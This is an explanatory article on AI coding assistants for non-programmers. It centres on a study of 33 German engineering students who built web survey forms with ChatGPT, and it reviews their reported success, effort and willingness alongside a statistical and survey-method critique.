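# AI coding assistants for non-programmers: task success, perceived effort and willingness to use them

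## How people without software training build applications with AI, and what studies ask them

AI coding assistants use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code, to write software from instructions in ordinary language. Professional developers adopted them first, mostly to finish lines and functions they had already begun. People who never learned to program now use them too, and they ask for whole applications, such as a survey form, a booking page or a small database of clients. Replit reports more than 40 million users, and its competitor Lovable reports more than 10 million projects. These figures don't measure how many people ended up with a working application. Researchers have begun to study that, along with how hard people find the work, how they rate their own skill, and whether they would use the approach in a job.

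### The working loop

In *Feasibility of AI-Assisted Programming for End-User Development*, Weber (2025) asked 33 students at a German university to build a survey form. To build such a form with an AI assistant, a student describes it in a chat window, giving its topic, the kinds of question and perhaps a follow-up question that appears only after a certain answer. The model returns HTML for the structure of the page, CSS for its look and JavaScript for its behaviour. The student opens the code in a browser and tests the form by ticking boxes and pressing the button. If the follow-up question fails to appear, the student describes the fault or pastes in the error text, and the model returns new code. This continues until the form does what the student wanted or the student gives up.

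Replit teaches beginners the same cycle, which it describes as "prompt, build, test, and refine". *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, calls the steps intent, generation, evaluation and refinement.

People can build applications with AI without reading the code. For the experiment in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) built a platform on which 100 students prompted, tested and refined small web applications without seeing the source code. People who judge a program only by its behaviour find only the faults that show up in the parts they try. Retesting also matters. In *Vibe Coding*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) points out that a request for one improvement can introduce errors into parts of the program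 that should not have changed, and he gives this as one reason to keep such software small and private.

The loop suits some programs better than others. Thorgeirsson and colleagues chose graphical web applications partly because they are easy to judge by looking but slow to write by hand. Weber's survey form can also be judged by looking, but a payroll calculation can look fine and be wrong. The tasks that researchers have picked are therefore probably better suited to the loop than much office work.

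Siddeeq and colleagues found 96 sources that discuss how AI coding sessions unfold. Of these, 49 describe rounds of prompting and patching that do not converge, and 46 describe the model losing track of earlier instructions. These figures count the sources that mention each problem, so they don't show how often sessions fail.

### What each kind of tool leaves to the user

The conversation is much the same in every tool. The chores around it differ a lot.

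A chat assistant such as ChatGPT returns code as text, so Weber's students saved it as a single file on their own computers and opened it in a browser. To collect answers, they also had to connect the form to a Google Sheet with a Google Apps Script, a small program that runs inside Google's office tools. They cited this connection as a difficulty more often than anything else, including prompting.

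An app builder takes over most of these chores. Lovable hosts the application and sets up a database, file storage and a login when the user asks for them in plain words. Its tutorial shows how to build a tool for managing clients, deals and invoices entirely from prompts. Bolt.new also writes the code in response to chat, runs it, and puts the result online through a hosting service (Pattnayak and Bohra, 2025, *Review of Tools for Zero-Code LLM Based Application Development*). To send e-mail from a Lovable application, the user still has to own the internet domain it is sent from. To use an online payment service such as Stripe, the user has to get a private key from that service and enter it. Anyone who moves the visible part of the application to another host becomes responsible for its deployment, logs and availability, and Lovable can no longer help with faults there.

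A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, works directly on a project's files. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) characterises agents by their ability to plan, execute and iterate on multi-step tasks with little human intervention. An agent can save files, run the program and act on error messages, so the user doesn't have to copy code and errors back and forth. But the user has to install the agent, decide which commands it may run, and usually provide the accounts for data storage and hosting.

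| Chore | Chat assistant | App builder | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the code | User copies it into a file | Platform keeps it | Agent writes the files |
| Running the program | User opens the file | Platform shows the running application | Agent can run it; user still tries it out |
| Storing data | User connects a data store, with instructions from the model | Platform sets one up on request | Agent writes the connection; user supplies the account |
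| Publishing | User finds a host | Platform hosts it | User supplies a hosting account |

The categories overlap. Claude Artifacts, a feature of Anthropic's chat assistant, runs code inside the chat product. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes widely about these tools, praised it as safe for complete beginners because the code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that allowed no network requests at the time. This restriction also kept users from building anything that needed outside data. Willison found far fewer safeguards in Cursor, a code editor designed for professionals.

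The table matters when interpreting success rates. A student who fails with a chat assistant may have described the program well but got stuck on the spreadsheet, a step that an app builder would have removed.

### End-user development before language models

Researchers wanted to let people build their own software long before ChatGPT, and they call this end-user development. Lieberman, Paternó and colleagues defined it in *End-User Development* (2006) as the methods, techniques and tools that let users of software, acting as non-professional developers, create, modify or extend a piece of software. Their everyday examples were spreadsheets, e-mail filters and word-processor macros. They argued that people's requirements vary and keep changing, and that going through a full development cycle with professionals each time would be too slow and expensive.

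Programming by people without software training has long been common. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, by Ko, Abraham and colleagues, cites a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas and queries.

Companies had a simpler motive, which was to avoid waiting for the IT department. Weber describes IT staff as a bottleneck that delays new digital tools, and employees who build their own as a way around it. Such tools tend to fit the work, and they cover niche problems that a central department would give the lowest priority. IxDF's *End-User Development*, an encyclopedia chapter, notes that professional developers have slow processes and often know little about each user's trade.

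People without software training usually built applications on low-code or no-code platforms, such as Bubble and Glide. On these platforms, the user chooses, connects and configures visual components such as forms, tables, buttons and automation steps. The platform hosts the application and includes ready-made connectors to business software. To show a language model's reply in a Bubble application, for instance, the user drags a text element onto the page and connects it to the model through a visual workflow. Pattnayak and Bohra note that anything beyond a simple workflow often still required some code or technical skill.

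Weber calls the newer approach AI-assisted end-user coding, meaning end-user development in which a language model writes the code from the user's instructions. Weber lists four advantages over the visual platforms, which are freer customisation, one environment in place of many separate tools, faster development, and no dependence on a single vendor. These come from discussion in the technology press, and Weber did not test them. No student in the study built the same form on a low-code platform for comparison. The older platforms also have hosting and connectors, which a plain chat assistant lacks. Their makers have added language models (Microsoft's Power Apps Copilot generates screens and a data model from a description), so no-code platforms and app builders are becoming harder to tell apart.

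### Vibe coding

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X for a kind of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the model proposed without reading the differences between versions, and pasted error messages back without comment. When a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this approach suited throwaway weekend projects. Karpathy was an expert programmer doing this for fun, and his post does not mention non-programmers.

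People disagree about how much the term "vibe coding" covers. Within weeks of its appearance, Willison objected that others were applying it to all programming with AI help. He uses it to mean building software with a language model without reviewing the code, and considers a developer who reviews, tests and can explain the code to be doing ordinary software development. Fowler makes the same distinction and calls the reviewed kind "agentic programming". The dictionary publisher Collins uses a broader definition, which includes any use of AI, prompted in natural language, to help write code. Collins made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year for 2025, as Kolirin (2025) reported for CNN in *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year*. A thesis survey, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Vibe Coding*, also defines the term broadly enough to include autocomplete and code that the user has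 checked and modified.

Siddeeq and colleagues give two definitions. The minimum one requires only that a person state their intent mainly in natural language and that a model write and revise the code. The stricter one also requires that the person read little or none of the code and accept or reject it mainly by how it behaves. Even proponents of the stricter definition have trouble maintaining the distinction. In May 2026 Willison admitted, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production software.

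The disagreement over the definition of "vibe coding" affects which survey results apply to non-programmers. A survey that recruits "vibe coders" under the broad definition will include professionals who inspect the model's code, and their results are weak evidence about people who can't. The strict definition, building software by prompting a model and judging it by running it, fits non-programmers because, unlike professionals, they have no choice but to leave the code unread.

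### Who counts as a non-programmer

Weber calls all 33 students non-programmers, though their experience varied. They studied industrial engineering, a degree in which students commonly take introductory programming classes, and had no further training as developers. Nine described their coding experience as "none", 20 as "some" and four as "good".

Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who already built software with AI. They classed respondents as non-developers if they reported no formal programming training and no professional experience, and as novices if they had completed tutorials, coursework or small personal projects but had little real-world experience. Under these definitions, most of Weber's non-programmers would be novices.

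People don't always classify themselves the same way twice, even with the definition in front of them. Fawzy and colleagues asked the classification question twice, about four weeks apart, and could match the two answers for 96 respondents. Of these, 25 (26%) chose a different group the second time. Seventeen of them moved toward the novice category, and only one moved between non-developer and professional. So non-developers and professionals are reasonably distinct groups, but the line between non-developers and novices is less clear.

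Thorgeirsson and colleagues scored their students on a test of computer science knowledge instead of sorting them into categories. Companies sometimes measure behaviour instead of knowledge. Replit's chief executive has claimed that 75% of its users never write a line of code, but that figure could include many people who know how to code.

The term "end user" doesn't indicate whether someone could have built an application without AI. Ko and colleagues define end-user programming by its purpose, which is to get a result mainly for oneself, and treat experience as a separate question. By their definition, a professional with decades of practice who writes a quick script for private use is doing end-user programming.

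### What researchers ask

Studies of non-programmers mostly report task success, perceived effort, self-rated skill and stated willingness to use the tools. Weber's German questionnaire covers all four, and its questions show how much the results depend on wording. The English versions here are paraphrases.

Students report task success by answering yes or no to whether they completed the task and now have a working survey. This is self-reported success, and each student decides what "working" means. One may have filled in the form once and seen no error, while another may have checked that every answer arrived in the spreadsheet. Checked success is determined by a test suite (a set of automatic checks on what the program does) or a grader, not by the participant. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had a human grader score every finished application. A grader who only uses an application will not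 notice that it exposes its users' passwords, but the standard is at least the same for everyone and does not depend on how pleased the builder feels.

The question about perceived effort is roughly whether the effort was reasonable for the result, with answers ranging from easier than expected, through appropriate, to difficult. This combines how hard the work was with how good the result seemed, so a student who struggled for five hours and loved the outcome could fairly answer "appropriate". Fawzy and colleagues instead ask people how far they agree, on a five-point scale, that "I usually reprompt several times to get usable results." That item measures a habit across many projects, so it cannot be compared with a rating of one task.

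The simplest way to measure skill is to have people rate their own coding experience as none, some or good. Weber asked the same question about HTML and web development, and had students rate their competence with AI as low, medium or high. Weber did not define "some", so an engineering student who compares herself with friends in computer science may well choose a lower answer than an office worker who once recorded a macro.

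To indicate their willingness to use this approach, the students said whether they would recommend that companies offer it and whether they would use it themselves in future. The first question allowed only yes or no, while the second also allowed "maybe". Some of any gap between the answers will therefore come from the answer options, since hesitant students could choose "maybe" only on the second question. The students answered the week after they were given the task, about a future job that most of them did not yet have.

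## A survey of 33 students who built a web form with ChatGPT

Weber ran the survey-form study at the University of Applied Sciences in Kempten, Germany, to find out whether non-programmers are able and willing to build basic digital tools with a language model. Other researchers had already let end users program robots through a language model or change low-code applications by chat. Promoters of vibe coding had seemed to address mainly skilled programmers.

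Weber posted the preprint on 5 December 2025, just before a conference in Fukuoka, Japan, that had accepted the paper. The final version was to appear in the proceedings, Unger and Meesad's *Advances in Natural Language Processing and Information Retrieval* (2026). All counts below come from the preprint.

### The students and their working conditions

Of the 33 industrial engineering students, 21 were at master's level and 12 at bachelor's level. They rated their own experience in five areas.

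| Self-rating | Master's (21) | Bachelor's (12) | All (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI tools: seldom / often / very often | 1 / 11 / 9 | 3 / 2 / 7 | 4 / 13 / 16 |
| AI competence: low / medium / high | 5 / 14 / 2 | 5 / 4 / 3 | 10 / 18 / 5 |
| Coding: none / some / good | 6 / 13 / 2 | 3 / 7 / 2 | 9 / 20 / 4 |
| HTML: none / some / good | 13 / 8 / 0 | 8 / 4 / 0 | 21 / 12 / 0 |
| Web development: none / some / good | 11 / 10 / 0 | 10 / 2 / 0 | 21 / 12 / 0 |

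Twenty-nine of the 33 students used AI tools often or very often. The typical participant had written a little code but knew nothing about making web pages. Their experience with AI probably helped them, so a firm whose staff rarely use such tools could expect a slower start.

The study began with an introduction of about 20 minutes, where the students saw a finished example form and heard an explanation of its parts and technical set-up. So they all knew from the start that the form would need a spreadsheet behind it. Someone starting alone has to work that out or learn it from the model.

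After that, conditions differed between the groups. Weber told the master's students to work in pairs, and their form counted as part of a graded assignment. The bachelor's students could do the task as an optional, ungraded lab exercise and got no instructions about working together. Weber didn't enforce these conditions strictly, so some students departed from them. Students could use the university's lab computers during lecture hours, bring their own devices or work at home. Weber encouraged them to ask the model to explain whatever they didn't understand.

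The students progressed much faster than Weber had expected, and the following week Weber asked them to fill in a questionnaire individually. Weber discarded one incomplete questionnaire and any that arrived after the deadline. The preprint doesn't report how many were late or how many students received the task. The 33 are therefore the students who answered in time, and some who tried the task and gave up may be missing.

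### Building the form, step by step

Weber kept the set-up simple by having students build each form as a single HTML file, so they didn't have to find a host for it. Students chose their own topics. Each form had to mix several kinds of input, such as tick boxes for multiple answers and radio buttons for a single one, and if possible should include a conditional follow-up question.

Weber suggested a starting prompt that asked the model how to design an HTML survey form for a given purpose, and recommended VS Code, a free editor from Microsoft, for saving and changing the code. A beginner can still make mistakes at this stage, such as pasting a corrected fragment into the wrong place, but can see the result on the screen and describe it to the model.

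At this point the form's submit button has nowhere to send the answers. The student has to create a Google Sheet, open its script editor, and paste in a separate piece of code. According to Google's guide *Web Apps*, the function that receives the data must be named doPost. Google runs it whenever a form sends answers to the script's web address, and the code inside it adds them to the sheet.

In a common version of the script, the name of each field in the form must exactly match the name used in the script, including capital letters. Michigan Tech's *Google App Script*, a course page on a similar set-up, tells students that the most important thing to check is whether the script picks up the right number of columns. A student who asks the model to add a question to the form may therefore get a form that looks complete but a spreadsheet that lacks the new answer.

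The form can't use the script until the student deploys it, which means publishing it at a web address. The student opens a menu, selects "Web app" as the type, and then chooses whose identity the script runs under and who may use it. For a public survey, the right settings are the student's own identity and "anyone". If the student chooses the visitor's identity instead, Google shows each respondent a consent screen.

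Google then asks the student to give the script access to their account and may display a warning. To get past the warning, the user has to click "Advanced", follow a link to the project and click "Allow", according to the instructions for *form-google-sheets*, a small package that sends web forms to Google Sheets. The warning also appears for scripts that people wrote themselves, because Google has not verified them, according to the documentation of *FormEasy*, a similar package. Workplaces train their staff to stop at such warnings, so a cautious beginner has good reason to give up here.

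Next, the student copies the script's address into the HTML file. Someone who is logged in to several Google accounts may get an address with a few extra characters that cause errors, and has to delete them. Google also provides a test address, ending in "/dev", that only people with editing rights to the script can open. If a student pastes the test address into the form, it may work for the student but not for respondents.

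Repairs to the script are harder to follow than repairs to the form. When a student saves corrected code in the script editor, the published address keeps running the old code. Google's *Create and manage deployments* explains that the user has to create a new version and then edit the deployment to point to it. A student who doesn't know this pastes in the model's fix, tries the form again, sees the same fault, and reasonably concludes that the fix was wrong. The student then asks the model to fix code that may already be correct.

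Even a student who inspects the traffic between form and script can be misled. The browser's log shows Google redirecting the request to a different address, which looks like a fault, but the developer Poehnelt describes this as normal for such a call. Some people can't finish the job on their own, even if they make no mistakes. If an organisation manages the account, the option of anonymous access can be missing until an administrator changes the sharing settings, as Agarwal points out in *How to Publish Google Script as a Web App*.

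Most of these errors look the same to the student, who presses the button and finds no new row in the sheet. A chat assistant has only the information the student gives it, and the student can easily leave out a setting chosen two menus earlier.

### The difficulties students reported

Weber asked the students an open question about what had given them trouble, then sorted each answer into one or more categories.

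| Difficulty | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Connecting the form to Google Sheets | 15 |
| HTML and web development | 7 |
| Writing prompts | 6 |
| Faulty code from the model | 4 |
| Analysing the answers in Google Sheets | 3 |
| Limits of the model, such as usage caps | 1 |

Weber does not break the 15 mentions down by step, so it is unknown how many students ran into a warning screen, a wrong address or an outdated version of their script. Faulty code came up only four times, but beginners may be bad at spotting it, and some of the trouble with Google Sheets may have started with a mistake by the model that the student couldn't recognise. The three students who mentioned analysis wrongly thought the task included evaluating the answers.

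*LLM-supported coding for multi-stage workflows*, from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, documents an attempt to build a more elaborate survey tool with language models. Its main finding is that the limiting factor was understanding how the parts of the system fit together, not generating the code. This is the record of one learning project, but the students in Kempten also struggled most where two systems had to be connected.

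Of the 33 students, 31 named ChatGPT, eight DeepSeek, three Perplexity, two Microsoft's Copilot, two Lovable and one Gemini, and some combined several. The two who used Lovable may have had less work with the connection, since it can set up data storage itself. The preprint does not list the versions used, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably write better code, though students would still have to use the Google menus.

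### Reported success and time spent

Twenty-four of the 33 students reported that they had a working survey form. The rest of the questionnaire's main results appear here by group.

| Question | Answer | Master's (21) | Bachelor's (12) | All (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working form | Yes | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| | No | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Effort for the result | Easier than expected | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| | Reasonable | 16 | 8 | 24 |
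| | Difficult | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Recommend to companies | Yes | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| | No | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Use it personally | Yes | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| | Maybe | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| | No | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Eighteen of the 21 master's students reported success, compared with 6 of the 12 bachelor's students. The master's students were further along in their studies, but they also worked in pairs and had a grade at stake, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Partners answered the questionnaire separately, so two reports of success may describe the same form, and the 18 successes could represent as few as nine forms.

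The master's students also spent longer on the task. Weber offered four time categories, labelled on the chart as under 1 hour, 2–3, 4–5 and over 6 hours, which leave no obvious place for someone who needed an hour and a half. The preprint charts hours by group and hours by success separately, but the counts fit together in only one way:

| Hours spent | Master's: succeeded / total | Bachelor's: succeeded / total |
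|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 2–3 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 9 |
| 4–5 | 8 / 9 | 0 / 1 |
| Over 6 | 7 / 9 | 0 / 1 |

Eighteen of the 21 master's students worked for at least four hours, compared with only two of the 12 bachelor's students. The table gives little support to the idea that bachelor's students failed because they stopped early. All six who succeeded needed only two to three hours, and the two who worked longer both ended without a working form. Among the master's students, everyone who finished within three hours succeeded, and two of the three failures came after more than six hours. Long hours can reflect difficulty as well as diligence, because people who are stuck keep working. Most cells contain so few students that one or two different answers would change these patterns.

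Weber writes that successful projects were spread across all the time categories. However, the only student who spent less than an hour did not succeed.

The students also classified their forms as simple or complex. A complex form had features such as elements that react to the respondent's input or checks on what the respondent types. Nearly half the students rated their form as complex, and Weber found no clear link between complexity and longer working time. The rest built forms without such features, although the instructions had asked for a conditional question where possible. They could still report success because the conditional question was voluntary.

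### Success and prior coding skill

The preprint doesn't compare students who had coded before with students who had not, although that is the obvious comparison for a study of non-programmers. Weber reports skill, success and effort only by group, and the individual answers are in an online appendix in German. The group counts still narrow down what the comparison could show.

Nine students, six master's and three bachelor's, rated their coding experience as "none". Only three master's students failed, so at least three of the six without experience succeeded. All nine could have succeeded, since six bachelor's students succeeded and only three had no experience. Between three and nine of the nine therefore succeeded, which is too wide a range to show whether coding experience helped.

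The limits are tighter for HTML. Between 12 and 19 of the 21 students who said they had no knowledge of HTML reported a working form. This is the study's most direct support for the idea that people can build software they couldn't have written themselves, although both skill and success were self-reported.

Six bachelor's students failed to build a working form, but only three bachelor's students called the task difficult. So at least three of those who failed rated the effort as reasonable or easier than expected, perhaps because they were thinking of what they had learned or had come close to finishing.

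### Recommending the approach and using it

Twenty-eight students would recommend that companies offer AI-assisted end-user coding to their employees. Only five would not, so at least four of the nine students who failed were in favour. That view can be reasonable, since a firm could, for instance, provide the training and connections that were missing in the lab.

Students were more hesitant about personal use, with 16 saying yes, 15 maybe and two no. Nine of the 21 master's students said yes and the other 12 said maybe, while seven of the 12 bachelor's students said yes despite their lower success rate. Spending six hours on a survey form may have made some of the master's students wonder whether they would do it again, particularly as free tools such as Google Forms produce a basic survey in minutes. The questionnaire had no question about their reasons.

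In another open question, Weber asked what companies should provide when they introduce the approach. Eighteen answers called for training, ten for a platform, and four for support from human experts or a community of users.

### Weber's conclusions beside the counts

Weber concludes that AI-assisted end-user coding could be a viable approach for organisations, and expects it to become more viable as the models improve and people get better at using them. The counts support this cautious conclusion, but several of the statements leading up to it are more favourable than the counts justify.

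Sixteen of the 33 participants gave a clear yes to adopting the approach in future. Weber writes that nearly all were willing, which is true only if "maybe" counts as willingness.

Weber also writes that most participants built a working form and connected it to a simple backend, the part of an application that stores the data, in a reasonable time. The success question did not cover the connection separately, and students mentioned trouble with it 15 times, so some may have reported success with a form that displayed properly but saved no data. Although 24 students found the effort reasonable, 20 of the 33 had spent four hours or more, and ten of these more than six.

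Among the measures firms could take, Weber gives most weight to a dedicated platform, although students asked for training almost twice as often. A platform with ready-made connections to a company's own systems would remove the step that caused the most trouble, and the company could use it to enforce its rules on data security and compliance. Weber acknowledges that such a platform could bring back some of the drawbacks of low-code tools but thinks the advantages would probably outweigh them. However, a company that buys one gives up some of its freedom from a single vendor, which Weber listed as one of the four advantages of AI-written code.

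Weber names four limits: the students' technical background, the differences between the two groups, the reliance on self-assessment, and the use of one person to categorise all the open answers. Weber considers this acceptable for a first exploratory study and suggests that the varied conditions may make the results easier to generalise. That suggestion is hard to accept, because the conditions varied within one degree subject at one university.

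For future work, Weber describes three ways of joining language models to end-user platforms. People can use platforms made for AI-assisted coding, such as Lovable. A model can operate an existing low-code platform by sending commands to it. Or a model can write a complete workflow as a file that the user loads into a low-code platform and runs. Weber tried this last option informally with Node-RED, a low-code tool common in home and industrial automation, and found that ChatGPT could produce workflows that Node-RED imported and ran. The students in Kempten did not test this option, so whether non-programmers could do the same is an open question.

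## What 33 self-reports can and cannot show

Of the 33 students, 24 succeeded with AI, a rate of 73%. This describes one group of students in one week, so it can't be treated as the rate for non-programmers in general. Another 33 students would probably have produced a different figure by chance. Chance variation is the easiest of the study's problems to handle, because anyone can calculate its likely size from the counts.

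### Margins from chance alone

The share of 33 students who report a working form will rarely match the true share among all similar students exactly. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true shares compatible with the sample. A good method produces a range that contains the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples.

The textbook confidence interval, which adds and subtracts a margin around the observed share, works badly in small samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true share. With 33 people and a true share of 50%, the 95% interval does so only 92% of the time. This rate doesn't rise steadily as the sample grows, since it is 95.1% for 17 people and 91.9% for 40.

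For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either of two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval. It keeps every true share under which the observed count would not be surprising. The formula is:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

Here x is the number of successes, n the number of people, p the observed share x/n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 24 of 33, the middle of the range is 25.92 / 36.84, or 0.704, and the margin is 0.306 × 0.477, or 0.146. The interval therefore runs from about 56% to 85%. The same formula gives these ranges for the study's other main results:

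| Result | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a working form | 24 of 33 | 73% | 56% to 85% |
| Found the effort reasonable | 24 of 33 | 73% | 56% to 85% |
| Would recommend it to companies | 28 of 33 | 85% | 69% to 93% |
| Would use it personally (clear yes) | 16 of 33 | 48% | 33% to 65% |
| Working form, master's students | 18 of 21 | 86% | 65% to 95% |
| Working form, bachelor's students | 6 of 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |

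The first range matters to a company planning a rollout, because about one employee in seven would need help at 85%, but nearly half would at 56%. The recommendation result is firmer because even the low end of its range is a clear majority. For personal use, the range extends well above and below half, so it is unclear from the counts whether most students like these would say yes.

The gap between the master's and bachelor's students looks large, at 36 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives it a p-value of about 0.044, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. This is the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the real one if the nine failures had fallen on the 33 students at random. If one more of the 12 bachelor's students had succeeded, the p-value would have been about 0.11.

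If Weber had accepted one late questionnaire from a bachelor's student whose form worked, the p-value would have risen to about 0.057. A result that depends on one response is weak evidence, and the data are compatible with a true gap of about 4 to 62 points.

### Partners who answered separately

These calculations treat every answer as separate evidence, but answers from two partners who built one form together are closer to a single piece of evidence. The master's students answered separately, and Weber's published results don't show who worked with whom.

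To see how much this could matter, suppose the 21 students worked as ten pairs and one student alone, partners always gave the same answer about success, and each bachelor's student built a separate form. The 18 successes then come from nine forms, and the three failures from one pair and the lone student. That makes 15 working forms out of 23, or 65%, with an interval from about 45% to 81%. The interval is now 36 points wide instead of 29, and it includes success rates below half. The gap between the groups becomes nine of 11 against six of 12, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.19.

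This bound is rough because some master's students ignored the instruction, some bachelor's students may have teamed up, and partners can disagree about whether a form works. Partners can certainly disagree about whether companies should offer the approach, so the interval for that question probably needs less widening.

A pair may succeed because one member had written some code before or was more patient with error messages. The success rate among pairs is therefore probably higher than it would be for the same people working alone, which is how an employee with a small office problem would usually start.

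The class was a convenience sample, meaning people chosen because they were easy to reach, and no formula corrects for that. The intervals apply to students like these, who study an engineering subject and, for the most part, use AI often. The true rate for office staff in their fifties could lie outside 56% to 85% without contradicting the study.

### Students who did not answer

Weber doesn't say how many students received the task, so the response rate can't be calculated. If the number were 45, for example, the 33 self-reports would leave out 12 students who never sent a usable answer.

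| If the 12 missing students had ... | Working forms | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| all succeeded | 36 of 45 | 80% |
| succeeded as often as the others | about 33 of 45 | 73% |
| succeeded one time in three | 28 of 45 | 62% |
| all failed | 24 of 45 | 53% |

If 12 students were missing from the sample, their unknown results would make the success rate uncertain by 27 points, about as much as chance does in the whole sample. If 15 were missing and all had failed, the true success rate would fall to one half.

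The missing answers probably make the results look better than they should. *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment*, a review of how health services ask patients about their care, cites evidence that non-response skews hospital ratings upward, and some evidence that it is related to how ill people are. By analogy, students whose form never worked had the least reason to fill in a questionnaire. This applies most to the bachelor's students, who could skip the exercise. A late questionnaire may also have come from someone still struggling with the spreadsheet. Even so, six of the 12 bachelor's students who answered reported failure.

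### Answering one's own lecturer

The students judged their own success, and beginners can easily miss faults, which probably also raises the success rate. Self-ratings can still reflect performance. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), 32 beginners tried to work out what AI-written code would do, and those who performed worse also tended to feel less successful.

Weber set the task during lectures at the university where Weber works, apparently for Weber's own classes. When a lecturer introduces an approach, shows a finished example and then asks whether companies should offer it, students get a fairly clear hint of the answer the lecturer hopes for. Such hints, which psychologists call demand characteristics, can lead participants to adjust their behaviour.

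Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured response bias in Bangalore. An interviewer showed people the same video clip on two identical phones and mentioned that one phone used her new video player. Of 100 university students, 49 preferred the clip in her player, 25 preferred the other and 26 saw no difference. The researchers then made the interviewer's clip visibly worse. Ten of 50 students still chose it, compared with one of 50 when she claimed no connection with either clip. The interviewers were graduate students with no power over the people they asked.

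Other researchers have found much weaker effects. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) ran five online surveys with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. On average this didn't change the results, and neither did paying people to give the expected answer. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) pushed participants in 11 standard tasks and estimated the likely effect at 0.13 standard deviations on average. For a yes-or-no question with a split like the one on recommending the approach to companies, that is about 5 percentage points, or one or two students. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from the recent evidence that the problem is limited and that good design normally takes care of it.

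The conditions in Kempten were closer to those in Bangalore. Mummolo and Peterson expected little effect online, because in laboratory studies the main source is the subtle cues researchers give participants in person. The Kempten students knew their lecturer and had sat through the introduction. Having a stranger collect the answers anonymously might have helped, but Weber mentions neither precaution. The setting therefore probably made the answers more favourable, possibly by more than 5 points, but it is unlikely to have created the majority. For the true number of students in favour to be 16, one short of a majority, 12 of the 28 who recommended the approach would have had to answer against their own opinion.

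People also tend to agree with statements or answer "yes" whatever the question, which pushes answers in the same direction. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, a paper on health surveys, explains that they do this partly because it takes less thought. "Yes" was the agreeable answer to both the question about success and the one about recommending the approach. Asking half the students whether companies should avoid the approach would have revealed this tendency. Researchers have used such reversed questions to show that it inflates estimates of belief in conspiracy theories. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traces one of the patterns in that work to careless and fraudulent respondents in a paid panel, who are less of a concern in a class of 33.

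The other habit is preferring whatever seems new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots that differed only in colour, font and a label reading "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new". Most of the Kempten students already used chatbots, but building a web page with one was probably new to them, and they gave their opinions within about a week.

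The effect of grading is harder to judge. Grading probably made the master's students more successful than employees with other work to do would be, because it gave them a reason to keep going. It also gave them a reason to claim success, but the risk of being caught handing in a form that doesn't work discourages false claims. Weber doesn't report the marks, which might have served as a check on the students' self-reports.

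### One question per topic and one person reading the answers

Each result comes from a single question, so anyone who misreads it or ticks the wrong box changes the count, and the researcher has no second answer to compare. Questionnaires such as the System Usability Scale, a common set of ten statements about how easy a product is to use, measure the same judgement with several items, so mistakes partly cancel out. Such mistakes don't favour either side, but they make differences between groups harder to detect. Broad questions also hide detail, and the review of patient questionnaires calls them crude because satisfaction is usually a mixture of opinions on several topics.

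The question on effort asks about both the work and the result but allows only one answer. Survey designers call such questions double-barrelled, and *From Opinions to Outcomes*, a guide to survey methods for critical-care researchers, advises against them.

The guide also recommends answer options that exclude one another. A student could truthfully have ticked all three options here, because "easier than expected" compares the work with a prediction, "reasonable" compares it with the result, and "difficult" describes the work itself. The 24 students who chose "reasonable" therefore probably include some who found the task hard. Their answers suggest that the work seemed worth doing, but are weak evidence of whether it was easy. The study of beginners reading AI-written code avoided this problem by asking about mental demand, time pressure and success separately.

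Weber alone sorted the free-text answers into categories. A single reader tends to find the themes they already have in mind, and we can't tell how many answers a second reader would have categorized differently. This may not matter much for the difficulties. "I couldn't get the answers into the sheet" is hard to misread, and the Google Sheets connection had 15 mentions while the next category had seven, so a few misplaced answers would not change their order.

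The count of ten students calling for a platform is less reliable. About 30% of the students wanted companies to make the approach easier, and Weber reports interpreting this as demand for a dedicated development platform. Some may have meant something else, such as clearer rules or a ready-made connection to a database, so the count is probably too high. Weber's main recommendation to companies relies on this interpretation. Two people could have checked it with little effort by sorting the answers independently and reporting how often they agreed. Anyone who reads German can still do this with the answers in the online appendix.

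### No group that used anything else

According to the preprint's abstract, AI-assisted end-user coding could complement or even replace low-code platforms. Weber tested only AI coding, so the finding that 24 of 33 participants finished doesn't show whether it is much better than low-code platforms, much worse or about the same. Perhaps 30 would have finished on a low-code platform, or perhaps 15.

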